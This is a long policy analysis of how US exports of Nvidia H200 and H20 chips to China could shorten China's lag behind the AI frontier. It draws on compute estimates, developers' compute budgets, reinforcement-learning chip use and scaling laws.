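The January 2026 rule on H200 licences caps sales to China at half of sales to US customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts US sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip at a little under two million the year before, which gives a cap of about 890,000. Selling that many would raise China's processing power by over 250% relative to its projected 2026 baseline. The sales figure may be too high, because IFP estimates that Nvidia made only 160,000 H100s and H200s in 2025, and an earlier IFP report gives a figure of 743,000 H100s. If the cap counts one year's sales and either IFP figure is close, the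 limit would be less than half of 890,000 unless AMD sold a great many chips. Nvidia seems to have expected a generous cap, since it later built about 500,000 H200s, largely for Chinese customers.

Only one of these estimates, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a length of time. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire assumes that Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, and that Huawei makes one million chips in 2026, at the high end of public forecasts. He finds that the sales would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost", meaning that China would acquire more compute in 2026 than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. The boost is measured in years of Chinese chip production, so it cannot be compared with the number of months by which China's models trail the frontier.

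The other estimates give only ratios of compute, which need a common base before they can be converted into months. IAPS, for example, puts 890,000 H200s at more than 250% of its baseline. An H200 has the processing power of one H100, so that baseline is at most 356,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's figure for China's total compute, 2.8 million, is about eight times that, so IAPS must be comparing the H200s with a single year's additions, as IFP and McGuire do. The table restates the estimates relative to both a year's additions and the total stock. The stock is ChinaTalk's 2.8 million plus each estimate's own figure for Chinese chips made in 2026.

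| Estimate | Assumed sale | Multiplier on one year's additions | Multiplier on total stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, H20 | 1.3 million H20s | not given | 1.07 (1.35 by memory bandwidth) |
| IFP, B30A at the pre-control share | chips worth 1.13 million B300s | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| IFP, H200, smallest unrestricted case | not given as a chip count | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| IAPS, H200 | 890,000 H200s | at least 3.5 | 1.3 |
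| McGuire, H200 | 3 million H200s | about 5 | 1.8 |

The gap between the columns is larger than most disagreements between the analysts. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, IAPS's estimate of 3.5 is worth 5.6 months of progress, but the same chips measured against the whole stock are worth about 1.1 months.

For a country, the total stock of chips is the better base for the multiplier, because chips remain useful for several years. IFP found that recent generations stayed in use for frontier training for about four years, so most of what China has bought since 2022 still counts. A multiplier based on one year's additions would be right only if older chips were useless for frontier training, or if analysts wanted to know how fast the stock was growing. A single company that received 280,000 H200s would multiply its own compute by far more than the national figure of 1.3.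 IAPS calculates that this many would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 as it stood in March 2026.

### What China has received

The United States let H20 sales resume in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then blocked the imports, and purchases did not pick up again. Chinese firms had already bought almost $18 billion of H20s, with the processing power of about 220,000 H100s according to Epoch AI. McGuire thought Beijing's refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. IFP expected any such restrictions to be short-lived and saw no sign that Beijing would block the H200, for which China had no equivalent.

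The H200 tested these forecasts. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow the sales. The January rule let officials consider applications one by one, and by May Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Beijing then held the chips back. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that a US trade official told Congress in mid-July that only a very small quantity had shipped. Citing the Financial Times, it also reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in the weeks before 19 August. American licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of these kept off the mainland, and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them.

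By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and small numbers had arrived by indirect routes. The story also cites a July report by The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training only, because it wanted firms to use Chinese processors for inference.

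On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also from Reuters, reports sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter excludes these sales.

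Nvidia did not disclose the number of chips. At the $40,000 to $55,000 per card that IFP reports for May 2025, $2.4 billion would buy between 44,000 and 60,000 H200s, and more if Nvidia charged less. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth about ten times that much, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales in that quarter. If 60,000 chips reached the mainland, they added about 2% to China's stock. At 15-fold annual growth, that equals about three days of frontier progress.

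Most published estimates describe what would happen if the sales went ahead, assuming that Chinese companies wanted the chips and the Chinese government would allow the purchases. IAPS went further and expected Chinese customers to get hundreds of thousands of H200s or their equivalents. Chinese companies did want the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on mainland China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that US rules allow. If each card had the processing power of an H20, the order would equal about 450,000 H100s, several times the H200s that appear to have arrived.

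The 600,000 H200s still matter because Beijing could release them quickly, which would raise China's stock by about a fifth. The United States would not need to approve any more sales if the existing licences remain valid.

### Whether imports add to Chinese supply or replace it

The chip sellers' argument that American chips mostly replace Chinese ones holds only if a lack of customers is all that keeps Chinese factories from making more.

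Huawei would probably have made about as many chips in 2026 with H200 imports as without them. IFP collected forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 235,000 to 600,000 H100s. McGuire's figure of one million Huawei chips is equivalent to at most 760,000 H100s. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, may limit output further. IFP calculates that China's own production of it in 2026 would be enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910Cs. In the estimates IFP cites, only 5% to 20% of Huawei's chips are usable. Factories with such limited supply sell whatever they can make. Beijing also tells firms to use domestic processors, which protects Huawei's sales even when imports are available.

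Domestic chipmakers' 41% share of China's AI server market in 2025 is consistent with this. Their share rose while export controls kept out competitors, and a large share of a market short of chips can still be a small amount of compute.

Imports could still slow Huawei over a longer period. Its software improves when skilled developers use it and report faults, and a company like DeepSeek would have less reason to do this if it had plenty of H200s. IFP replies that Beijing already pushes companies to work with Huawei, and that better software would be of little use while Huawei cannot make enough chips. Beijing has kept out H200s that Chinese companies want, which supports the first point. But the concern is about chips Huawei might sell in 2028 or later, so it hardly affects a multiplier for 2026.

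Legal sales are more likely to replace smuggled chips than domestic ones. A company that can buy an H200 with a warranty has little reason to pay a smuggler three times the price, and IFP's scenarios for the B30A assume that smuggling would stop. Epoch AI notes that grey-market demand seemed to fall when the United States first lifted the H20 ban. Its central estimate is that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. IAPS's implied baseline of 356,000 is too small to include smuggling at that rate. If smuggling would otherwise have continued at the 2025 rate, and legal sales of 890,000 H200s ended it completely, China's additions in 2026 would rise from 836,000 to about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, a multiplier of 1.5 instead of 3.5. The true multiplier is probably between the two, because buyers who want Blackwells would keep smuggling them.

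Chinese firms might also give up some of the chips they rent abroad once they could own H200s at home. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres makes this less important. If American officials enforce it strictly, Chinese firms will lose rented compute whether or not they can import H200s, so the imports would not displace it. China's total compute would also be smaller without the overseas chips, so IAPS's 890,000 H200s would multiply it by 1.4 instead of 1.3.

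## How the added chips are spent: training, experiments, reinforcement learning and inference

The months of progress gained from a chip sale depend on how many of the chips reach a leading project and what that project does with them. Even a perfect count of imported chips gives only the multiplier for the whole country, but individual companies build the models, and each divides its chips among several uses.

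### Concentration in one project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. Later figures look similar. Epoch AI finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China would be about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the fivefold gap between the American and Chinese shares in 2024 corresponds to a lag of 7.1 months.

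No American company uses all of America's chips. The AI Futures Project put Google at about 15% of world compute, OpenAI at 5–10% and DeepSeek at barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026 and soon gives one national project 10% of world compute, two-thirds of China's total. The leading American company grows to 15–20%. The fivefold gap between the countries then shrinks to a gap of 1.5 to 2 times between that company and the Chinese project, worth only 1.8 to 3.1 months of progress.

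The group chose assumptions that favour China: Washington enforces the controls poorly and American compute stays scattered, while China centralises almost completely within about a year. Newer data make the American leader look smaller than in the scenario. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 10–15% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Two-thirds of ChinaTalk's total would be 1.9 million. Without the chips that Chinese firms use abroad, which a national project could hardly move into one place, two-thirds would be 1.2 million, about what Anthropic had. In theory, China already had enough compute for a project on the scale of the leading American ones, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole.

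So far there is little sign of such a project. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October 2026 that three big companies from other parts of the Chinese tech industry had begun developing their own large language models. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a state plan to join the country's computing resources over the coming decades into one grid that users could draw on like electricity. The plan would spread access to the pooled chips, and a grid of distant data centres is much better suited to running models than to training a very large one.

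The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would raise China's compute stock about 1.2-fold, worth a little under a month of progress, but the gain for any one company depends on how many of the chips it gets. If ten companies shared them equally, one that already had 150,000 H100-equivalents would get 60,000 chips and have 1.4 times as much compute, worth 1.5 months. If it got all 600,000, its compute would grow fivefold, worth 7.1 months. American licences allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, which works against concentration, but IAPS argues that exporters can't stop anyone from redirecting chips once they are inside China.

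Concentration also helps explain how China produces strong models with so little compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many or sell them widely. RAND therefore expects the shortage to limit how many Chinese companies are at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and the scale at which they can offer them. It also says that training could become harder if clusters keep growing, since matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

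### A developer's compute budget

A developer's compute spending goes to research and development (R&D) and to inference for customers. R&D includes final training runs, experiments, synthetic data (training material that a model writes) and models that are never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI combined these with press reports about Anthropic.

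| Developer | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | not given | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | not given |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The last column comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses 12-month periods for the two Chinese companies, so it only partly overlaps with the dollar figures. The paper converts the operations needed to train each released model into dollars, assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a range for how much of a chip's peak speed a training run achieves. The estimates are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final training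 bill, and without that product line the company's share falls to about 12%. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail or researchers stop to find errors, so final runs make up a larger share of the calculations than of the money.

A final training run can occupy a large cluster and still use a small part of a developer's research compute for the year. If a developer devotes 40% of its research chips to one run for three months, the run uses 10% of that year's research compute.

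Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend relatively more on final runs, because they can copy what worked elsewhere and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to confirm or reject it. Chinese developers do spend heavily on experiment compute, even though they are following others.

A developer can enlarge its final training run without new chips by giving it a larger share of its R&D compute. Raising that share from 10% to 40% makes the run four times as large, which is worth about six months of progress at the 15-fold annual rate. The developer can do this only once, and it must cut the compute for its other research by a third, which may leave it with worse methods later. A strong model from a developer short of chips may therefore reflect a large one-off share of its compute budget. New chips would let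 the developer keep the large run and restore the experiments.

Compute does seem to be what these companies lack. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In December 2026 MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave his company's new M4 model 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, according to a report in the state-run Global Times (Chi and Xu, 2026, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*).

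### How reinforcement learning uses chips

Reinforcement learning now uses part of the compute in both experiments and final training runs, and it uses chips differently from pre-training. A typical round for a reasoning model has four steps.

1. The developer gives the model a problem with an answer that a computer can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. The model writes many attempts, each of which may run to thousands of tokens.
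3. A program grades the attempts, for example by running the code against a set of tests.
4. The chips process the graded attempts again and adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

The second step is ordinary inference, the same work as answering a customer, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. For every new token, the chip must read the model's parameters and the key-value cache, a stored record of the text so far. This cache grows with every token and can become larger than the model in long attempts. *Ban the H20*, a guest article by Somala for ChinaTalk, reports that chips use only about 10% of their peak processing power while generating tokens, compared with 30–50% in training, because they spend so much time waiting for data from memory.

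These figures give a rough estimate of how a round divides a chip's time. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Processing it in the fourth step, the update, takes about 6, because the chip runs the model forward and then works backwards to calculate the adjustments. Generation is therefore only a quarter of the operations, but it runs at 10% of peak speed, while the update runs at 40%. At those speeds, the 2 operations take as long as 20 would at full speed, and the 6 take as long as 15. Generation therefore occupies about 57% of the chip's time, and between 50% and 63% over Somala's whole range of speeds for training. The share is higher if the developer throws away some attempts or uses another model to grade them.

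In reinforcement learning, a chip with fast memory but little processing power, such as the H20, can generate tokens while stronger chips do the updates. The H20's peak processing power is about 15% of the H100's. If it reaches 40% of its own peak, it generates tokens about 0.6 times as fast as an H100. At that speed, a developer that adds 2.2 H20s for every H100 can move all generation to the H20s, and its H100s can complete 2.3 times as many rounds as before, even though the H20s add only 33% to its total processing power.

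The H20s don't have to be in the same building. Each attempt is independent of the others, so groups of chips in different places can generate attempts and send back the finished text. Somala points out that many of the "10,000-GPU clusters" Chinese companies advertise are really disconnected chips in several places. This is a serious handicap in pre-training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but much less of one in inference. Such chips are also suited to generating synthetic data, for the same reason.

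### The dispute over the H20

In April 2025 IFP used this argument to call for a ban on the H20. US officials had designed the export limits when developers used inference mainly to serve customers, but by 2025 inference had become part of making the models. IFP argued that the 1.3 million H20s on order would help Chinese companies write synthetic data and do reinforcement learning, and that no Chinese chip could replace them, since Huawei's Ascend 910C was slower at inference than even the H100. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so producing H20s left fewer chips for American buyers. IFP proposed limiting memory bandwidth as well as processing power.

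Somala added that older chips stay useful for inference much longer than for training, with the previous generation reaching perhaps 60–70% of the current one's performance. An H20 sold in 2025 could therefore help Chinese developers for many years, and Washington would lose more by waiting to restrict inference chips than it had with training chips.

The continued usefulness of old chips also weakens the case for a ban. If a previous-generation chip does 60–70% of the work, China can also generate attempts for reinforcement learning on its large stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s, and on Huawei's chips. Blocking the H20 would then reduce the number of inference chips without cutting off any capability. Somala goes further and argues that a 30-fold advantage in inference efficiency could outweigh a 15-fold American lead in hardware. This is hard to accept because it rests on the claim that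 inference with DeepSeek's R1 cost 27 times less than with OpenAI's o1. That figure matches the ratio of the two companies' list prices, so it includes OpenAI's profit. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies can use them.

Better software is the more serious objection, because it reduces the need for fast memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the key-value cache by over 90%, and Somala accepts that this leaves processing power as the main limit for short and medium-length texts. The H20 has little processing power, so to generate tokens 20% faster than an H100 running at 10% of its peak, it would have to run at 80% of its own peak, about twice what chips usually reach even in training. If better software lets the H100 run at 30% while generating, the H20 can be at most half as fast. Developers keep moving in this direction. Yan said that MiniMax's M4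 uses a form of attention in which only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations. Even with compression, memory still limits very long texts, and the reasoning models and agents that developers most want to train produce such texts.

On balance, IFP was right that processing power understates the H20, but memory bandwidth overstates it. Counted by processing power, the 1.3 million chips would have added about 7% to China's stock. Counted by memory bandwidth, they would have added about 35% to a stock of about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, which is larger because this measure also raises the value of the H20s already in China. The chips' value for building models was probably between the two, since reinforcement learning is only part of a developer's R&D and pre-training gains very little from an H20. There is little direct evidence of what Chinese companies did with the H20s they had.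 IFP's main example is Tencent, whose own reports suggest that it may have used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

The ban wasn't a clean test, because Washington lifted it after three months and Beijing then blocked the imports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, which may differ from real performance. This happened partly because Nvidia's official sales had paused, so it is weak evidence of whether Huawei's chips made up for the missing H20s.

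### How much room reinforcement learning had to grow

The H20 debate took place while compute for reinforcement learning was growing unusually fast. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much training compute as o1, which had come out only months earlier. Developers could make such a jump because reinforcement learning had started out using very little compute.

Suppose that pre-training a model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Raising it tenfold again, to 100 units, increases the total to 200, or 82%. A third tenfold increase, to 1,000 units, would require 5.5 times as much total compute. Compute for frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, so that step would take about a year. A developer that starts with reinforcement learning at 1% of pre-training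 compute can therefore scale it up tenfold twice before its growth slows to that of the whole compute budget.

Progress at the frontier seems to have sped up, if METR's finding about Anthropic is right, although some forecasters expected the leading developers to reach this point in 2026 and progress to slow as a result. The speedup does not prove that reinforcement learning still gives larger gains than pre-training, because the leading developers don't publish how they divide their compute between the two, and better methods, data and tools could also explain it. There is no good reason for an estimate made in late 2026 to count a chip used for reinforcement learning as worth more to the leaders than one used for pre-training.

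New chips may buy a follower more months of progress than the formula gives. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses ten times as much for o1. If a Chinese developer still uses only a small fraction of its compute for reinforcement learning, it can still make some of the early increases that take little compute. It can't avoid the need for compute by copying alone. *Keeping up with the GPTs* cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that broad reasoning ability usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error at large scale.

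### When half the new chips serve users

How many months a developer gives up by using new chips to serve customers depends on how it was dividing its chips before. If S is its existing stock, r the share of that stock in R&D, N the number of new chips in H100-equivalents and q the share of those in R&D, its R&D compute grows by a factor of

m = 1 + (q × N) / (r × S)

Suppose a developer with 200,000 H100-equivalents receives 400,000 more. The table converts m into months at the 15-fold rate, for a developer that has been using nearly all its chips for R&D, as Z.ai did, and for one that has been using half, as OpenAI did in 2025.

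| New chips that go to R&D | All existing chips in R&D | Half of existing chips in R&D |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3×, 4.9 months | 5×, 7.1 months |
| Half | 2×, 3.1 months | 3×, 4.9 months |
| None | 1×, 0 months | 1×, 0 months |

For the first company, using half of the new chips to serve users cuts the gain from 4.9 months to 3.1. The second company gains 7.1 months if it puts all the new chips into research, and 4.9 if it keeps its old division of chips. The gain falls by less than half in each case because the formula is logarithmic.

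The most likely buyers of H200s, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, have large consumer businesses and probably resemble the second company more than Z.ai does, though they don't publish the split. Beijing reportedly wants them to use H200s only for training and Chinese processors for inference, which may push them towards the top row. Such a rule, or an American rule requiring the opposite, would matter less than it seems to because companies can reassign their old chips. If a company may use its new chips only for inference, it can move its old ones to research, up to the number it had been using to serve customers.

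Chips that serve users bring benefits that an estimate in months leaves out. IAPS calculates that with 100,000 H200s DeepSeek could in theory serve over 800 million users a month, about as many as OpenAI reported. That figure of 8,000 users per chip looks optimistic. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of that compute for inference. With around a billion users, it served about 1,150 per H100-equivalent used for inference. At that ratio, 100,000 H200s would serve about 115 million people. Part of the difference comes from OpenAI's business customers and from long reasoning and agent tasks, which take far more tokens than a chat. DeepSeek could reach more people by giving each one less computation.

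RAND considers the capacity to run AI systems to be America's real advantage. It describes these systems as virtual employees whose number depends on compute, and estimates that the United States, with roughly ten times China's compute, can employ about ten times as many. The newest chips may widen this gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its processing power grew 2.6-fold. H200s belong to an older generation, so an importer would gain less agent capacity from them than one would expect from their count in H100-equivalents.

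Serving users also earns money for later research, though so far only the largest developers have earned much. Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on inference compute. The remaining $1.8 billion would cover 44% of its R&D compute, before salaries and other costs. After inference compute, MiniMax had $15 million left over in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai had $18 million in the first half of the year, each about a tenth of the company's spending on R&D compute.

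## How capability rises with compute

A developer that puts new chips into training gets a better model, but each extra operation helps less than the one before. In the simplest case, steeper diminishing returns reduce how much capability each month of progress represents, but not how many months a shipment of chips is worth.

### The scaling law for training loss

During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is high when it assigns a low probability to the token that comes next. An average loss of 2 over a large text corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among e², or about seven, equally likely tokens.

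When developers enlarge a model and its training data together, the loss falls along a smooth curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic scaling law in this form:

L = a + b × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, a is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove, and b × C^(−α) is the reducible part. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. With 3.5 times the compute, the cut is about 6%.

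The figure of 0.05 comes from fits that leave out the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published exponents and finds that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they set a to zero, which treats the whole loss as reducible. The 2022 study behind the Chinchilla model fitted a floor of 1.69 and got an exponent of about 0.15 for the loss above it. By that estimate, ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, but little reducible loss is left at today's scale. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version with a = 1.7, b = 1070 and α = 0.155. It gives a loss of 1.84 at 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.80 at 10²⁶, a fall of 2.3%. With no floor and an exponent of 0.05, the loss would fall by 11%.

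Small experiments cannot settle which curve is right. Ferbach and colleagues trained models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and their fitted exponent rose from 0.048 to 0.074 as they raised the floor from almost zero to about 1. The best-fitting curve had two exponents, about 0.2 for small runs and 0.03 for larger ones. Their largest runs used roughly 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest known frontier run used about 500,000 times as much compute.

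### Why scores on tasks need not flatten

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted without difficult skills. Only a tiny share of text depends on arithmetic, for example, so a model that learns to calculate barely lowers its loss. Small improvements in per-step accuracy also have a large effect on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 50-step task 8% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task 22% of the time.

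Scores on any one benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises. Ho and colleagues, who merged 38 benchmarks into one scale, treat a score as a function of the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The score barely changes while capability is well below the difficulty, then climbs quickly and levels off near 100%. Capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

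The contrast with loss is clearest in the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods stay nearly the same across sizes. Task length rises with training compute to the power of about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as long. Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their capability scale into task length gives a factor of 4.2. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by between 2% and 11%, but roughly triples or quadruples the length of task a model can handle.

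The 0.45 figure rests on two model families, and most of the task lengths were estimated from benchmark scores. The line also flattens for the largest models, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest version had too little data for its size. Correcting for this improves the fit, but some flattening remains.

### Why returns to scale cancel out

Suppose that the capability of both the leader and the follower equals k × ln E, plus a constant, where E is effective compute and k measures returns to scale. An infusion that multiplies the follower's compute by m adds k × ln m to its capability. The frontier's effective compute grows at the rate g_C + g_A, so its capability rises by k × (g_C + g_A) a year. Dividing the first by the second gives

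months = 12 × k × ln(m) / (k × (g_C + g_A)) = 12 × ln(m) / (g_C + g_A)

and k has disappeared. At 15-fold annual growth, a multiplier of 3.5 is worth 5.6 months whether a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 5 points on some capability scale or 20. In the first case the follower gains 2.7 points while the frontier gains 5.9 a year. In the second it gains 10.9 while the frontier gains 23.5.

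The result does not depend on the logarithm. If the two developers' capability depends on effective compute through the same curve, the infusion moves the follower to a point on the curve that the frontier passed on an earlier date. That date depends only on how fast the frontier's effective compute has been growing. An official who hears that scaling has "hit a wall" therefore has reason to care less about each month, but no reason to expect the chips to buy fewer months.

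### When returns do change the months

Returns to compute affect the estimate again if an analyst divides the follower's gain in points by the frontier's current speed and the capability curve bends between the follower and the frontier. The Llama 3.1 models show what a bend might look like. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115, 125 and 129. Since Meta used the same training text for all three, compute rises roughly in proportion to size. The score rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8 and 70 billion versions, but by only 4.6 between the 70 and 405 billion versions, although the uncertainty ranges for the two larger models overlap.

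Suppose a follower is on the steep stretch and the leader is on the flat one. A 3.5-fold infusion lifts the follower by 5.9 points. The leader, which gains 5.4 points a year at 15-fold annual growth, would now need 13 months to gain that much. But the follower's backward-looking lag shrinks by only 5.6 months, because the leader also climbed the steep stretch quickly when it was there.

A change in the shares of progress from compute and algorithms has a more lasting effect. Ho and colleagues infer g_A by dividing the yearly gain from better methods by k, so an error in k becomes an error in g_A. By their figures, if compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for 48% of progress, and a 3.5-fold infusion is worth 4.5 months. If k, the return to compute, halved while better methods added as much as before, compute's share would fall to 31% and the infusion's value to 2.9 months.

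Across the three Llama families, k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20. At the measured rate of frontier progress, a 3.5-fold multiplier is worth 3.3 months with the lowest value and 5.5 months with the highest.

Some methods, however, help only at large scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), separates methods that help at every scale from "compute-dependent" ones. In their experiments with small models, the first kind gave gains equivalent to using up to 3.5 times as much compute. The second kind made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it could reconstruct, measured in logs, to two scale-dependent changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

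If an infusion let a developer reach the scale at which such a method starts to work, and the method doubled the developer's efficiency, a 3.5-fold multiplier would become sevenfold, worth 8.6 months instead of 5.6. Chinese developers already have most of the known gains of this kind. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of a large model for each token, bring most of their benefit above about 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek used such a design for DeepSeek-V3 and trained it with 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million to train Llama 3.1-405B, which is no better. An infusion would bring extra efficiency only from methods that need a larger scale than Chinese companies have reached.

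Tasks with a threshold are the remaining exception. For example, a model either can or cannot find a certain kind of software flaw reliably enough to be useful. Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, improves at the same rate, and receives chips worth 5.6 months of progress. If the leader gained the ability seven months ago, the follower already has it and the chips change nothing. If the leader gained it three months ago, the follower gets it now instead of in three months. If the leader will gain it two months from now, the follower gets it 5.6 months sooner than it would have. The average estimate is correct only in the last case.

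### What a tenfold increase buys

In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises a model by about one standard deviation, or perhaps 1.2, within the distribution of human ability in a profession. In a profession of two million people, moving from three standard deviations above average to four would raise someone's rank from about 2,700th to about 63rd. He assumes that the same tenfold increase also allows three times as many copies of the model, each running 1.25 times as fast.

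Greenblatt converts GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's exam percentiles into standard deviations and finds that GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 on advanced placement calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, which implies a gain of roughly one standard deviation per tenfold increase. The reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved on the one before by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and in a mathematics contest. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar gap between o1-preview and o1 is plausible.

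Two other comparisons suggest higher returns. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger, about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, which would imply six standard deviations, though Greenblatt adjusts this down to between three and five. The training curve of the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. He gives more weight to the language models, which is sensible, since brains differ in far more than size. But the language-model evidence is also limited. The exam comparison uses one pair of models, and its result is divided by a difference in effective compute that Greenblatt had to guess. He describes the error bars as huge.

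The ECI is a better measure for models beyond the range of human exams. Epoch AI designed it to be linear, so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. At the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year, six months of progress adds about seven points, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026). When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length, so seven points would be a factor of about 2.6. Models without reasoning training gained only three points every six months.

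The fit dates from September 2026. Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model in November, so the scores may have shifted slightly. The table compares the estimates.

| Measure | Tenfold compute | 3.5-fold compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss, no floor, α = 0.05 | down 11% | down 6% |
| Training loss at 10²⁵ FLOP, floor of 1.7 | down 2.3% | down 1.4% |
| Task length, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | 2.8 times as long | 1.8 times as long |
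| Task length, converted from the scale of Ho and colleagues | 4.2 times as long | 2.2 times as long |
| ECI points, from the Llama families | about 9 | about 5 |
| ECI points, from the frontier trend at 15-fold growth | about 12 | 6.5 |
| Human standard deviations, Greenblatt | about 1.2 | about 0.65 |

The first ECI row is the average k of 0.168 converted into ECI points, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-5's scores on both scales. It is lower than the second row because the two rest on different assumptions. If ten times the compute adds nine points, effective compute must be growing more than 30-fold a year for the frontier to rise 14 points a year. Alternatively, developers may get more from each unit of effective compute than they did when Meta trained the Llama models, which are now more than two years old.

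### Whether developers with little compute catch up

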